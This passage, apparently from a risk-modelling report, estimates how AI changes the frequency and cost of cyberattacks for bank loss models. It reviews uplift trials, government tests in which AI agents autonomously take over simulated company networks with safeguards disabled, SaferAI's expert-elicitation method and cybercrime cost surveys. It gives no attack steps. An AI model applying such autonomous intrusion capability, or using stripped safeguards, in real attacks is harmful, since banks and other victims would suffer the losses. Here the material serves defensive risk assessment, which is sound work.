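Contest results point the same way but are weaker evidence. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, reported that 87 of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge in its NeuroGrid contest, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams, so the AI teams' success rate was about 1.6 times as high. The contest lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI,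 so the AI teams may have been more motivated or more skilled. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest, because it sells training to the companies that read its report.

### Agents on simulated networks

Agents have improved quickly enough to change what we can learn from trials with people. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent must take over in many steps. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one range, "The Last Ones", and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8 with the same amount of computation. Ten times as much computation raised performance by up to 59%, and an operator needs money but no skill to add it.

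Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A later version finished it in 6 of 10. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an infrastructure fault. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computation, although a setup error had given the model a head start (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network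 on Its Own?* (2026)).

In these tests, three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, while twelve out of twelve make a rate below 78% unlikely. These ranges apply only to repeated attempts on one network and don't cover the much larger question of how the agent would do on a different one.

Agent tests also lack the comparison group that a trial has. They measure what AI can do alone, but m depends on how much more attackers achieve with AI than without it. Human working time is the obvious comparison, but it is itself an estimate. AISI put the time a human expert would need for The Last Ones at 14 hours in one publication and 20 hours in a later one, so a speed-up calculated from the later figure is over 40% higher.

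Agents have been less successful on real software. The security evaluator Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that its predecessor had missed, some in widely used software. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any elite challenges.

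### From a trial result to a frequency multiplier

Suppose a share u of the K attackers adopts AI. Their attempts, n, rise by a factor v (volume uplift) and their chance of success, p, by a factor w (efficacy uplift). The others carry on as before. The new attack rate is

K × [(1 − u) × n × p + u × (v × n) × (w × p)]

Dividing by K × n × p gives the frequency multiplier:

m = 1 + u × (v × w − 1)

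Take a trial in which people with AI succeed 1.5 times as often and need three quarters of the time for each attempt. If they use the time they save to attack again, they make 4/3 as many attempts. If 40% of attackers adopt the tool,

m = 1 + 0.4 × (1.5 × 4/3 − 1) = 1.4

An adopter causes twice as many losses as before, but the attack rate as a whole rises by only 40%, because most attackers haven't changed. Adoption has a large effect on the result:

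| Combined uplift for adopters (v × w) | 10% adopt | 40% adopt | 80% adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 8.2 |

No trial measures u, because the experimenter decides who gets the AI, so the 40% is an assumption and may be low. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all in mainland China, and 95% had used AI tools for the work in the previous twelve months. If criminals use AI at the same rate, m in the worked case is 1.95. There is less evidence on criminals themselves, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

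Strictly, u is the share of losses that adopters caused before they used AI, which can differ from their share of attackers. If the 40% who adopt AI were the most active criminals and caused 60% of losses, m is 1.6, but if they were beginners who caused 10%, m is 1.1. New attackers also raise m. If AI brings in 20% more attackers, each causing a quarter as many losses as the average attacker did before, they add 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which takes m from 1.4 to 1.45. A trial can't measure this effect because all its participants have already agreed to attempt an attack.

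A modeller can also count the same gain twice. Yu and colleagues gave everyone eight hours, so their participants' results already reflect faster work as well as better work. The 4.3 ratio for break-ins is an estimate of v × w, and multiplying it by a separate speed-up would exaggerate m. With 40% adoption it gives

m = 1 + 0.4 × (4.3 − 1) ≈ 2.3

and the ends of its 95% interval give an m of 1.2 and 5.8. So one of the most carefully matched trials, with adoption taken as known, still leaves the attack rate anywhere from slightly higher to almost six times as high. The value to enter in the loss model is the mean, which in a range this lopsided is above the central estimate of 2.3.

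RAND's speed ratios are harder to use because they compare only people who finished a challenge. If AI helped some weaker participants finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on, the AI group's finishers include more slow workers, and the ratio understates the speed-up.

### Why one fast step adds little

A trial usually tests part of an attack, and the rest of the work may take as long as ever. Let f be the share of the total work that AI speeds up and s the factor by which it does so. The time for one attack falls from 1 to (1 − f) + f/s, and the number of attacks in a given time rises by

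1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a step makes up 20% of the work and AI does it ten times as fast, the total time falls to 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of what it was, and output rises to only 1.22 times its original level. Even if the step took no time, output would reach only 1.25 times that level. With 40% adoption and no change in the chance of success, the tenfold speed-up gives an m of 1.09. Applying the trial's tenfold figure to the whole attack would give 4.6.

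The share of the work that AI speeds up therefore matters more than how fast it does any one part. In the worked case, AI doubles the speed of half the work, which raises output to 4/3 of its original level. If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, output would be about 3.6 times as high.

The experiments show some of these bottlenecks. In EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), people tried to work out what programs do from their compiled code. Novices with AI understood the code as well as experts, but AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, where false alarms made people perform worse. Yu and colleagues also ran their agent alone for the same eight hours. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average participant with AI, yet never got into the internal network. It kept working on one system, but a participant whose agent had stalled at the same place told it to try another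 system and got in.

The newest agents have removed that bottleneck, at least on AISI's range. When a model can take over a network alone in about five hours for $50, the break-in is cheap and f becomes large. The remaining steps then limit a criminal's output: choosing victims who are worth attacking, getting paid, and moving the money without getting caught. Those steps still depend largely on people and on banks' controls, and none of the hacking trials measures them. If they take up 40% of a criminal's time, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its current level, however good the agent is, until criminals automate those steps too.

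### How far the conversion holds

Trial participants have a few hours, earn a modest fee (about $150 in the study by Yu and colleagues) and risk nothing, whereas criminals have months, can buy ready-made tools from one another, and face prison. These differences affect how often people succeed, but m depends only on the ratio of success rates with and without AI, which could be similar in both groups. However, the ratio seems to vary with skill. The RAND novices gained more than the technical participants did, though not significantly, and AI-written phishing emails beat generic ones but not an expert's. The sensible approach is to estimate uplift separately for each skill level and weight the results by the losses each level causes. This requires u, v and w for each group of attackers, and few of those estimates exist.

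Experimenters can usually measure only a step that comes well before a loss. Heiding and colleagues counted clicks, but a bank loses money only if the victim also gives something away and the fraudster gets a payment past the bank's checks. If AI changes only the number of clicks, the later steps cancel out of the ratio and w carries over unchanged. But if the extra people who click are warier, w is lower for losses than for clicks. Suppose AI gets 1.5 times as many clicks, but the extra clickers are only half as likely to lose money. Then w is 1.25 instead of 1.5, and m in the worked case drops from 1.4 to 1.27.

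Detection could make a bigger difference than any of this. AISI's early ranges had no defenders, and an agent paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Nobody was watching Zero Energy either. If defenders stop the same share of attacks with and without AI, m is unaffected, because detection cancels out in the same way. But suppose they stop half of the attacks that people run and three quarters of those that AI helps to run. The 1.5 turns into 0.75, and

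m = 1 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 4/3 − 1) = 1.0

so the whole increase disappears. There is some reason to expect AI-assisted attackers to be easier to notice. In the study by Yu and colleagues, participants with AI made 505 attempts on systems that they had instructions to leave alone, and participants without it made 8. On the other hand, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests that includes machines with defensive software, found that leading models could adapt an attack to get past it. Nobody has published a trial that compares detection rates for the same attackers with and without AI, which is probably the measurement a loss modeller needs most.

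Developers' safeguards seem to only delay criminals' access to a model's full cyber capabilities. AISI switched them off for its Zero Energy tests, so the public versions of those models would help a criminal less. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. They are also cheaper to run. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. A test without safeguards is therefore a fair guide to what criminals can get about half a year later, if the gap holds.

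Success in a test can also overstate what AI adds if attackers could already do the same thing without it. A criminal who can buy a working tool gains little from a model that can write one. For similar reasons, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that capability tests should feed into a model of the whole attack, with probabilities for each part, rather than serve as measures of risk on their own. The formula for m is a very simple model of that kind.

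Trial results also go out of date quickly. RAND's participants finished in January 2026, and most could not complete the harder challenges in eight hours with AI's help. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, with models available that April. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person giving the instructions needed no knowledge of security. By the time RAND published the original trial in late May, its main result no longer described what a novice could do.

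This will keep happening because AI's hacking ability is improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of a hacking task by how long an expert would need to complete it. It estimates that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, and later models have done better than the trend predicted. RAND published its trial about nine months after starting it, long enough at that rate for the task length to grow between three and four times.

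Scaling m by the same factor would be a mistake, because losses don't grow in proportion to task length and bottlenecks elsewhere don't double in speed every five months. It is more reasonable to use a trial for findings that change slowly, such as who gains most and at which step, and to rerun its tasks with each new generation of agents, as RAND did, to check whether the size of the gain still applies. However, defenders use the same models, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attackers alone leave out what AI does for defence, so even a new trial measures m against out-of-date defences.

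AI's effect on the most skilled attackers is the hardest to measure. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale, from amateurs to top-priority operations by institutions with strong cyber capabilities, and trials with volunteers cover the lower levels. Researchers can't recruit an intelligence service's staff and randomly deny half of them AI. These attackers may also spend months on one chosen target, with secret tools they won't reveal to researchers. Attacking a live bank as an experiment would be a crime. RAND's harder chains have a milder form of the same problem, because the ratio can't be calculated when almost nobody succeeds in either group.

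Partial substitutes include experienced penetration testers, who are the closest match to skilled attackers among people who will take part in a trial, and Irregular's challenges on real software, which resemble what such attackers do. People who already succeed most of the time have little room for efficacy uplift, but AI could still increase the volume of their attacks. If a shortage of experts limits the number of these operations, agents that can do an expert's work could raise it a great deal. A bank that takes m from volunteer trials has evidence about its ordinary losses but very little about the attackers most likely to cause the single enormous loss that dominates its worst years.

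## Expert estimates tied to AI test scores

Trials measure only the AI that exists when they run, and they can't include the most skilled attackers. An alternative is to measure AI ability with standard tests and ask security experts how much that ability would change each part of the attack rate. SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, has done this in the most detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and Murray and colleagues applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method can cover state spies and AI systems that don't exist yet, but it relies on judgement at almost every step.

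### Six steps to a dollar figure

1. Choose the attacks to model. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds of possibilities, and the team narrowed them to nine.
2. Split each attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each factor if attackers get no real help from AI.
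4. Choose tests that indicate how capable the attackers' AI is.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could pass those tests up to a given difficulty.
6. Simulate many times to combine the estimates into a range for expected annual damage.

The first three factors are the K, n and p of the attack rate, except that they describe attacks on all potential victims worldwide rather than on one firm.

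The nine attackers range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a leading state's best espionage unit. The others are data thieves, sellers of stolen passwords, gangs that overload companies' systems, ransomware gangs that attack small or large companies, and states that sabotage small or large electricity companies. Financial institutions are the main victims in the system overload scenario, and regional banks are among the victims in the invoice fraud and data theft scenarios.

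### A baseline built from guesses

Murray and colleagues published one baseline in full, for ten-person ransomware gangs that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Nobody has counted these gangs, so the researchers estimated their number from a larger group. They assumed there were about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its makers and share the proceeds, and that about 200 of them were ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through flaws in software exposed to the internet, which leaves about ten gangs.

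They estimated attempts in three ways, which disagreed. A gang's working hours allow about 150 attempts a year, records of successful attacks imply about 350, and paying ten people regularly enough to keep them together would take about 400. They settled on 200. Each attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, with chances of success between 50% and 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. A success costs the victim an average of $165,000 in ransom (30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000) and $650,000 in recovery. The baseline is therefore

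10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

with about 128 successful attacks.

The inputs are very uncertain. The number of gangs, for example, ranges from 1 to 40. It is also unclear what counts as an "attempt". By one count there were 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 for every criminal in the business. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransoms in their baseline to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. That supports the ransom figure, but ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled cost.

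An outside expert also reviewed each baseline. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, in the material they sent to one reviewer. The reviewer disputed all three.

A worldwide total is of little use to a bank, but the bank can use the frequency multiplier m, because some errors in the baseline cancel out of a ratio. The bank has to check which years its own λ comes from. If it estimated λ from losses in 2021 to 2025, some of those attacks already had help from AI, and applying the full m would count that help twice.

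### Test scores as a measure of attackers' AI

The researchers looked at more than 20 sets of security tests, or benchmarks, and rejected most because they used multiple-choice questions or had another AI model grade the answers. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks were not already ranked, so the researchers had a language model rank them in four ways, merged the lists, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

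The experts need a single point on the difficulty scale, but AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from OpenAI's o3 model, which found the flaws in the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 by difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the fourteen easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the fifteenth would take the total past 113, so they treated o3 as able to do those fourteen tasks and nothing harder.

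This conversion discards information that matters for attacks. A model that can do tasks 35 and 41 has abilities that the fourteen easiest tasks don't require, and an attacker needs only one flaw that works. o3 also had three tries at each task, which inflates its score. Newer models had no published results, which makes the state of the art look weaker than it was.

Neither benchmark tests deception or negotiation. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, which covers cryptography well, to estimate AI's effect on whether victims pay a ransom, and acknowledged the poor fit. The phishing scenario has the same problem, and it had the largest uplift of the nine scenarios with the AI of 2025. Its estimates must come mainly from what the estimator already believes about AI-written emails, because the test scores contain almost no information about phishing.

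### From a score to an attack

The model that connects scores to damage is a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one to another means that the second quantity's probabilities depend on the first. Here the test scores are at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps of the attack and the damage. The chance that an attack succeeds is

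P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ means that step i succeeds and B is the score on the relevant benchmark. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. There is no need to model what happens after a failure, because one failed step ends the attack. Where either of two methods, A and B, would complete a step, and the attacker can try both, its chance of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

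Using the same score for several steps accounts for some of the dependence among them, since better AI makes them easier at the same time. Treating every step as either a success or a failure is a simplification, because in a real break-in a gang might steal half the files it wanted and still get paid.

### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one scenario, the ransomware attack described above. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts estimate, discuss and estimate again. In each round, every expert gave fifty sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each set contained a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Forecasters with strong track records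 led an online discussion between rounds. The work can take an expert up to a month part-time, so the team left out any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

Experts disagreed mainly about whether technical skill is what limits ransomware. Some pointed out that joining an established operation is harder than the hacking. LockBit, once the largest operation, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code, although victims may not believe threats from a gang without a reputation. Experts also disagreed about the number of attempted attacks. Some argued that AI would speed up the slowest technical work, and others that a gang might not want to launch many more attacks because they would attract attention.

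The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and this difference grew as the AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that probabilities can't exceed 1, but the disagreement is still a problem for estimating m, because volume uplift comes entirely from the quantities.

Some answers also suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to improve, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts should have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert.

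### Turning estimates into distributions

A best guess and a range have to become a probability distribution before anyone can simulate from them. For probabilities, the team fitted beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched over a range from a to b. If its most likely value is c, its mean is

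(a + 4c + b) / 6

The mean can be far from the most likely value. The baseline for the number of gangs has a most likely value of 10, with a 5% probability of being below 1 and a 5% probability of being above 40. A PERT distribution from 0 to 64 with the same most likely value roughly matches those figures, and its mean is (0 + 4 × 10 + 64)/6, or about 17.

The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Drawing all the values from one person preserves any consistent optimism or pessimism, but it also gives outliers a lot of influence. If eight experts think AI doubles the attack rate and the ninth thinks it multiplies the rate by 20, the average is 4. In the human estimates for the ransomware scenario, the mean was above the 75th percentile. A loss model needs the mean of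 m, and with nine experts that mean can depend largely on one or two people.

### A language model in place of the experts

Human estimates took a month per scenario, so collecting them for all nine attacks was impractical. Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate the remaining eight scenarios, along with the ransomware scenario so that they could compare its results with the human ones. They gave the model five expert roles, including a network defender and a malware analyst, and asked for one round of estimates from each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

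In the ransomware scenario, the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and differed by at most 15%. The simulated quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimated increase in total damage was much larger than the simulated one, in places more than ten times as large.

The agreement on probabilities may not mean much, because most steps had a high baseline that both groups could see, which left little room to differ. The simulated experts also differed less than real people did, perhaps because one model playing five roles doesn't produce five independent opinions. For some factors, the estimates fell when the AI was supposed to be more capable, which can't be right, because a more capable AI could still do everything a weaker one could. The results for the other eight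 scenarios come from this method, and there are no human estimates to compare them with.

### How much uplift the estimates imply

Murray and colleagues calculated results for two levels of AI. The first, "state of the art", is AI as of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and the best published BountyBench score was 12.5%. The second, "saturated", is AI that reliably solves nearly everything on both benchmarks. State-of-the-art AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and saturated AI raised it further.

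They presented most multipliers as charts, but for the ransomware scenario they also published percentiles for each factor, based on the simulated experts. With distributions like these, the mean is close to the 5th percentile plus 0.95 times the most likely value plus the 95th percentile, all divided by 2.95. Applying that to each factor gives approximate averages:

| Average value, ransomware against smaller companies | No AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated AI |
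|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 17 | 25 | 29 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 259 | 293 | 346 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5.1% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Damage per success | $1.0m | $1.2m | $1.1m |
| Volume uplift | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Efficacy uplift | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Frequency multiplier m | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

AI makes these attacks more common without making each one much more expensive. The increase comes more from attack volume than from efficacy, and new gangs add more of that volume than existing gangs do by attacking more often. The human experts' multipliers would be higher, perhaps several times higher, because they expected much larger increases in the quantities.

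These values of m assume that every attacker uses AI and that developers' safeguards don't hinder them. If only 40% of attackers used AI, the adoption formula used for trial results would give an m of roughly 1.4 for the 2025 AI and 2.0 for saturated AI. Both are lower than the 2.3 from the trial with penetration testers at the same rate of adoption, but within its range of 1.2 to 5.8.

Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution by taking logarithms, which turn the product of the four factors into a sum. A factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the sum of all four logarithms. With the saturated values in the table, new gangs account for about 39% of the rise in damage, better success rates for 31%, extra attempts for 21% and costlier attacks for 8%.

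Across the nine scenarios, attempts per attacker were never the largest cause of uplift. The language model's explanations were that more attacks bring more risk of arrest and that gangs lack the infrastructure to run them. If that is right, loss modellers would be wrong to assume that AI mainly lets existing criminals attack more often. But this is a judgement about criminals' behaviour on which the human experts were divided, and the simulated estimates were less reliable for quantities like this one.

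Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of gangs attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. In the sabotage pair, the number of attackers targeting large electricity companies rose relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on the large companies grew more slowly. The ransomware result is mildly reassuring for a large bank, though the estimates for large companies have a flaw.

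### Why damage appears to fall in two scenarios

Expected damage fell with the 2025 AI in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. According to the language model's explanations, AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way and sometimes mislead them. That could happen to an attacker new to the tools, but a capable spy agency would presumably stop using a tool that made its work worse.

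The shape of the estimates is the more likely cause. The baselines for these attacks have wide ranges with long upper ends, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones. For example, the baseline for the number of gangs has a most likely value of 10 and a mean of about 17. If the estimate with AI has a most likely value of 11 but a range of only 5 to 20, its mean is (5 + 4 × 11 + 20)/6, or 11.5. The mean has then fallen by about a third, even though the most likely value has risen by 10%.

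Murray and colleagues suggest both causes. Since narrow ranges can lower the mean in any scenario, the seven increases may also be too small. In several of those scenarios, at least one factor fell but others more than offset it. An obvious remedy is to ask experts directly for the ratio to the baseline, so that the uncertainty about the baseline is the same with and without AI.

### Which column describes the present

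The 2025 results are for an older generation of AI than attackers now use. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of it in late 2025. The newest models can take over AISI's hardest simulated network, so they should be able to solve most contest puzzles. The saturated column is therefore probably the closer guide to attacks involving the best current AI.

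BountyBench is less certain, because it requires finding real flaws in real software, and GPT-6 Astra still failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges of that kind. For criminals who rely on open-weight models, which are some months behind, the right value of m may lie between the values in the two columns.

The saturated results also can't be extended to more capable AI, because the experts gave estimates only up to the hardest tasks on each list and the network has no value beyond them. A model that can just manage the hardest task gets the same score, and therefore the same m, as one that does it easily. Murray and colleagues require that the best models score well below the maximum on any benchmark they use, so continuing the method means finding harder tests and asking the experts again, which takes months. Benchmarks are cheaper to rerun than trials, but that advantage lasts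 only until models reach the top of the scale.

### Uncertainty about an average is not a bad year

For the ransomware scenario with 2025 AI, the simulated total ranges from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. Each run of the simulation draws one possible value for every factor and multiplies them to get the expected annual damage if those values were true. The runs differ because the right values are uncertain. The upper figure therefore means there is a 5% chance that the average year costs more than $1.75 billion. It is not an estimate of the damage in a bad year, as a bank's 99.9% quantile is.

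The firm described earlier has ten losses a year, an average annual loss of $7.4 million and a 99.9% quantile of about $177 million. If every expert knew its attack rate and average severity exactly, the SaferAI method would return $7.4 million in every run, so even its 99.9th percentile would be $7.4 million. The firm's real losses would still vary enormously from year to year. Better evidence narrows the SaferAI range, but it doesn't make a single huge loss any less likely.

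Murray and colleagues state this in the body of their paper, but their abstract is easy to misread because it refers to the probability that "annual cyber damages" exceed some amount. They list a two-level simulation, with an inner loop for random variation within a particular year, as a possible extension that they left out to keep the method simple. The inner loop would need a severity distribution, which the experts didn't supply. The experts' range for recovery costs, from $0.3 million to $1.5 million without AI, describes uncertainty about the average, and individual losses vary far more.

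The same gap affects the mean. People find it hard to picture a catastrophic loss and weight it correctly when estimating the mean, so Murray and colleagues expect their totals to be too low where losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. It makes sense for a bank or insurer to use the ranges for attackers, attempts and success rates as evidence about m, and to get severity from elsewhere.

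### Direct estimates as an alternative

Splitting an attack into so many parts may not be worth it. A modeller could instead describe an AI system in detail to the same experts and ask how much damage they expect. Their answers could include feedback effects that multiplying four factors misses. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals will take it up. As losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, governments may step in, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. Experts might also agree on every small question and still reject the total because they disagree with how the modeller combined the answers, and their agreement would then hide the largest uncertainty.

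The case for small questions is that they are easier to answer and show a modeller exactly where two experts disagree. They also show where AI helps, which a single total can't. But Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a question has drawbacks. An expert who answers a broad question can allow for attack routes that no model lists, and experts who answer narrow ones may each picture a different attack, so that the combined answer describes none of them.

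Treating the factors as independent understates m when AI raises both the number of gangs and their chance of success, and the two are linked. Suppose the number of gangs is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and the chance of success equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If the two are unrelated, the average number of successes per round of attempts is 20 × 10%, or 2. If high success rates attract more gangs, so that 10 gangs go with 5% and 30 with 15%, the average is (0.5 + 4.5)/2, or 2.5. Statistical tools can model the link, but the experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link too, and they already struggle with fifty estimates.

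Defence probably matters more, and it has the opposite effect. Murray and colleagues hold defences at their baseline level because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is reasonable for the first months after a new model appears, but over the several years that a bank's loss data cover, it makes their m closer to an upper limit in this respect. They also can't calculate m for an attack that nobody has attempted, because the baseline rate is zero and the ratio is undefined.

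Neither approach has proved more accurate. For a loss model, it is probably best to ask experts both kinds of question. If the product of the answers to the smaller questions differs greatly from the direct answer, the structure is missing something, and the modeller can ask the experts what it is.

### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues also propose Bayesian networks for attacks that use AI, with AI-assisted phishing as their case study, but their aim is to determine when the risk from an AI model becomes intolerable, so that its developer or a regulator can act. Several developers have published limits of this kind, and most define them by what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Jackson and colleagues think these limits should be quantitative and more closely tied to evidence about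 real attacks.

Their network is designed to use more kinds of evidence than SaferAI's. Besides benchmarks, it can use the results of red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and it can update its probabilities as new information arrives. That would help a loss modeller, because there is direct evidence on phishing, such as measured click rates, that neither Cybench nor BountyBench contains. Their analysis of phishing also covers AI-based countermeasures, which SaferAI's models leave out. But a threshold gives only a yes-or-no result for one AI model, so an insurer would still have to convert the network's probabilities into a number of losses, and would need to know how many criminals use that model.

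Unlike a qualitative warning, SaferAI's estimates can be tested against data. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent year-on-year figures showed no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model. The estimate of 3.5 for ransomware against smaller companies is the same kind of prediction, and testing it requires annual loss figures collected the same way every year.

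## Surveys of what cybercrime costs today

A frequency multiplier is a ratio, so modellers need an estimate of existing damage to convert it into dollars. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers, from the AI policy organisation GovAI, wanted a figure that AI developers could compare with the damage limits in their safety policies. Their estimate is a single total for all cybercrime, including online fraud, whereas SaferAI built its baselines scenario by scenario.

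### Why published totals differ so much

Lukošiūtė and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, which ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Seven came directly from their sources, and the team worked out the other 20 from other people's data with rough assumptions. In principle, every total is a sum over types of crime:

total damage = Σ (potential victims × yearly victimisation rate × average cost per incident)

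These three factors are what insurers call exposure, frequency and severity. An error in any of them causes a proportional error in the amount that crime adds to the total.

Many of the estimates in the trillions of dollars come from cybersecurity companies. According to the research team's summary of GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, commercial incentives may inflate such figures. The security company eSentire put the cost for 2024 at $9.5 trillion without publishing a method. A contributor to the forum page *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* traced a figure of $8 trillion for 2023 to a report that named no source for it and required a business email address to download. The contributor found the figure implausible because it would amount to about $1,000 for every person in the world.

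RAND's 2018 economic models gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion for the global cost of cybercrime. The first two calculate how much value attacks could destroy but leave out the probability of an attack, so they estimate severity but not frequency. The second also counts every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third takes the share of revenue lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies it to whole sectors, although incident databases mostly record expensive incidents. Its total would be about 22% of world output. Lukošiūtė and colleagues treat all three figures as theoretical maximums and note that RAND did not aim to measure actual losses.

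Crime reports understate losses because most victims never file one. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, and the centre's head once estimated that 10% to 12% of victims complain. Multiplying the reported losses by 10 for unreported crime, and by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world economy, gives a global estimate of $631 billion. If victims report 90% of losses, the same method gives $70 billion. The factor of 10 is probably too high, since people who lose a lot have more reason to complain.

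### How three sources make $500 billion

Victim surveys avoid this problem by asking a random sample of people or firms what happened to them. For businesses, Lukošiūtė and colleagues used the 2025 edition of a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which covered 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% of them had noticed a breach or attack. About 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. The team scaled this up as follows:

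| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the worst incident, averaged over all firms | 43% × 16% × £8,260 × 1.28 (dollars per pound) | $727 |
| Add the year's other incidents | × 3 | $2,180 |
| All UK businesses with employees | × 1.43 million | $3.1 billion |
| Add the public sector | × 1.8 | $5.6 billion |
| Scale to the world economy | × 32 | $180 billion |

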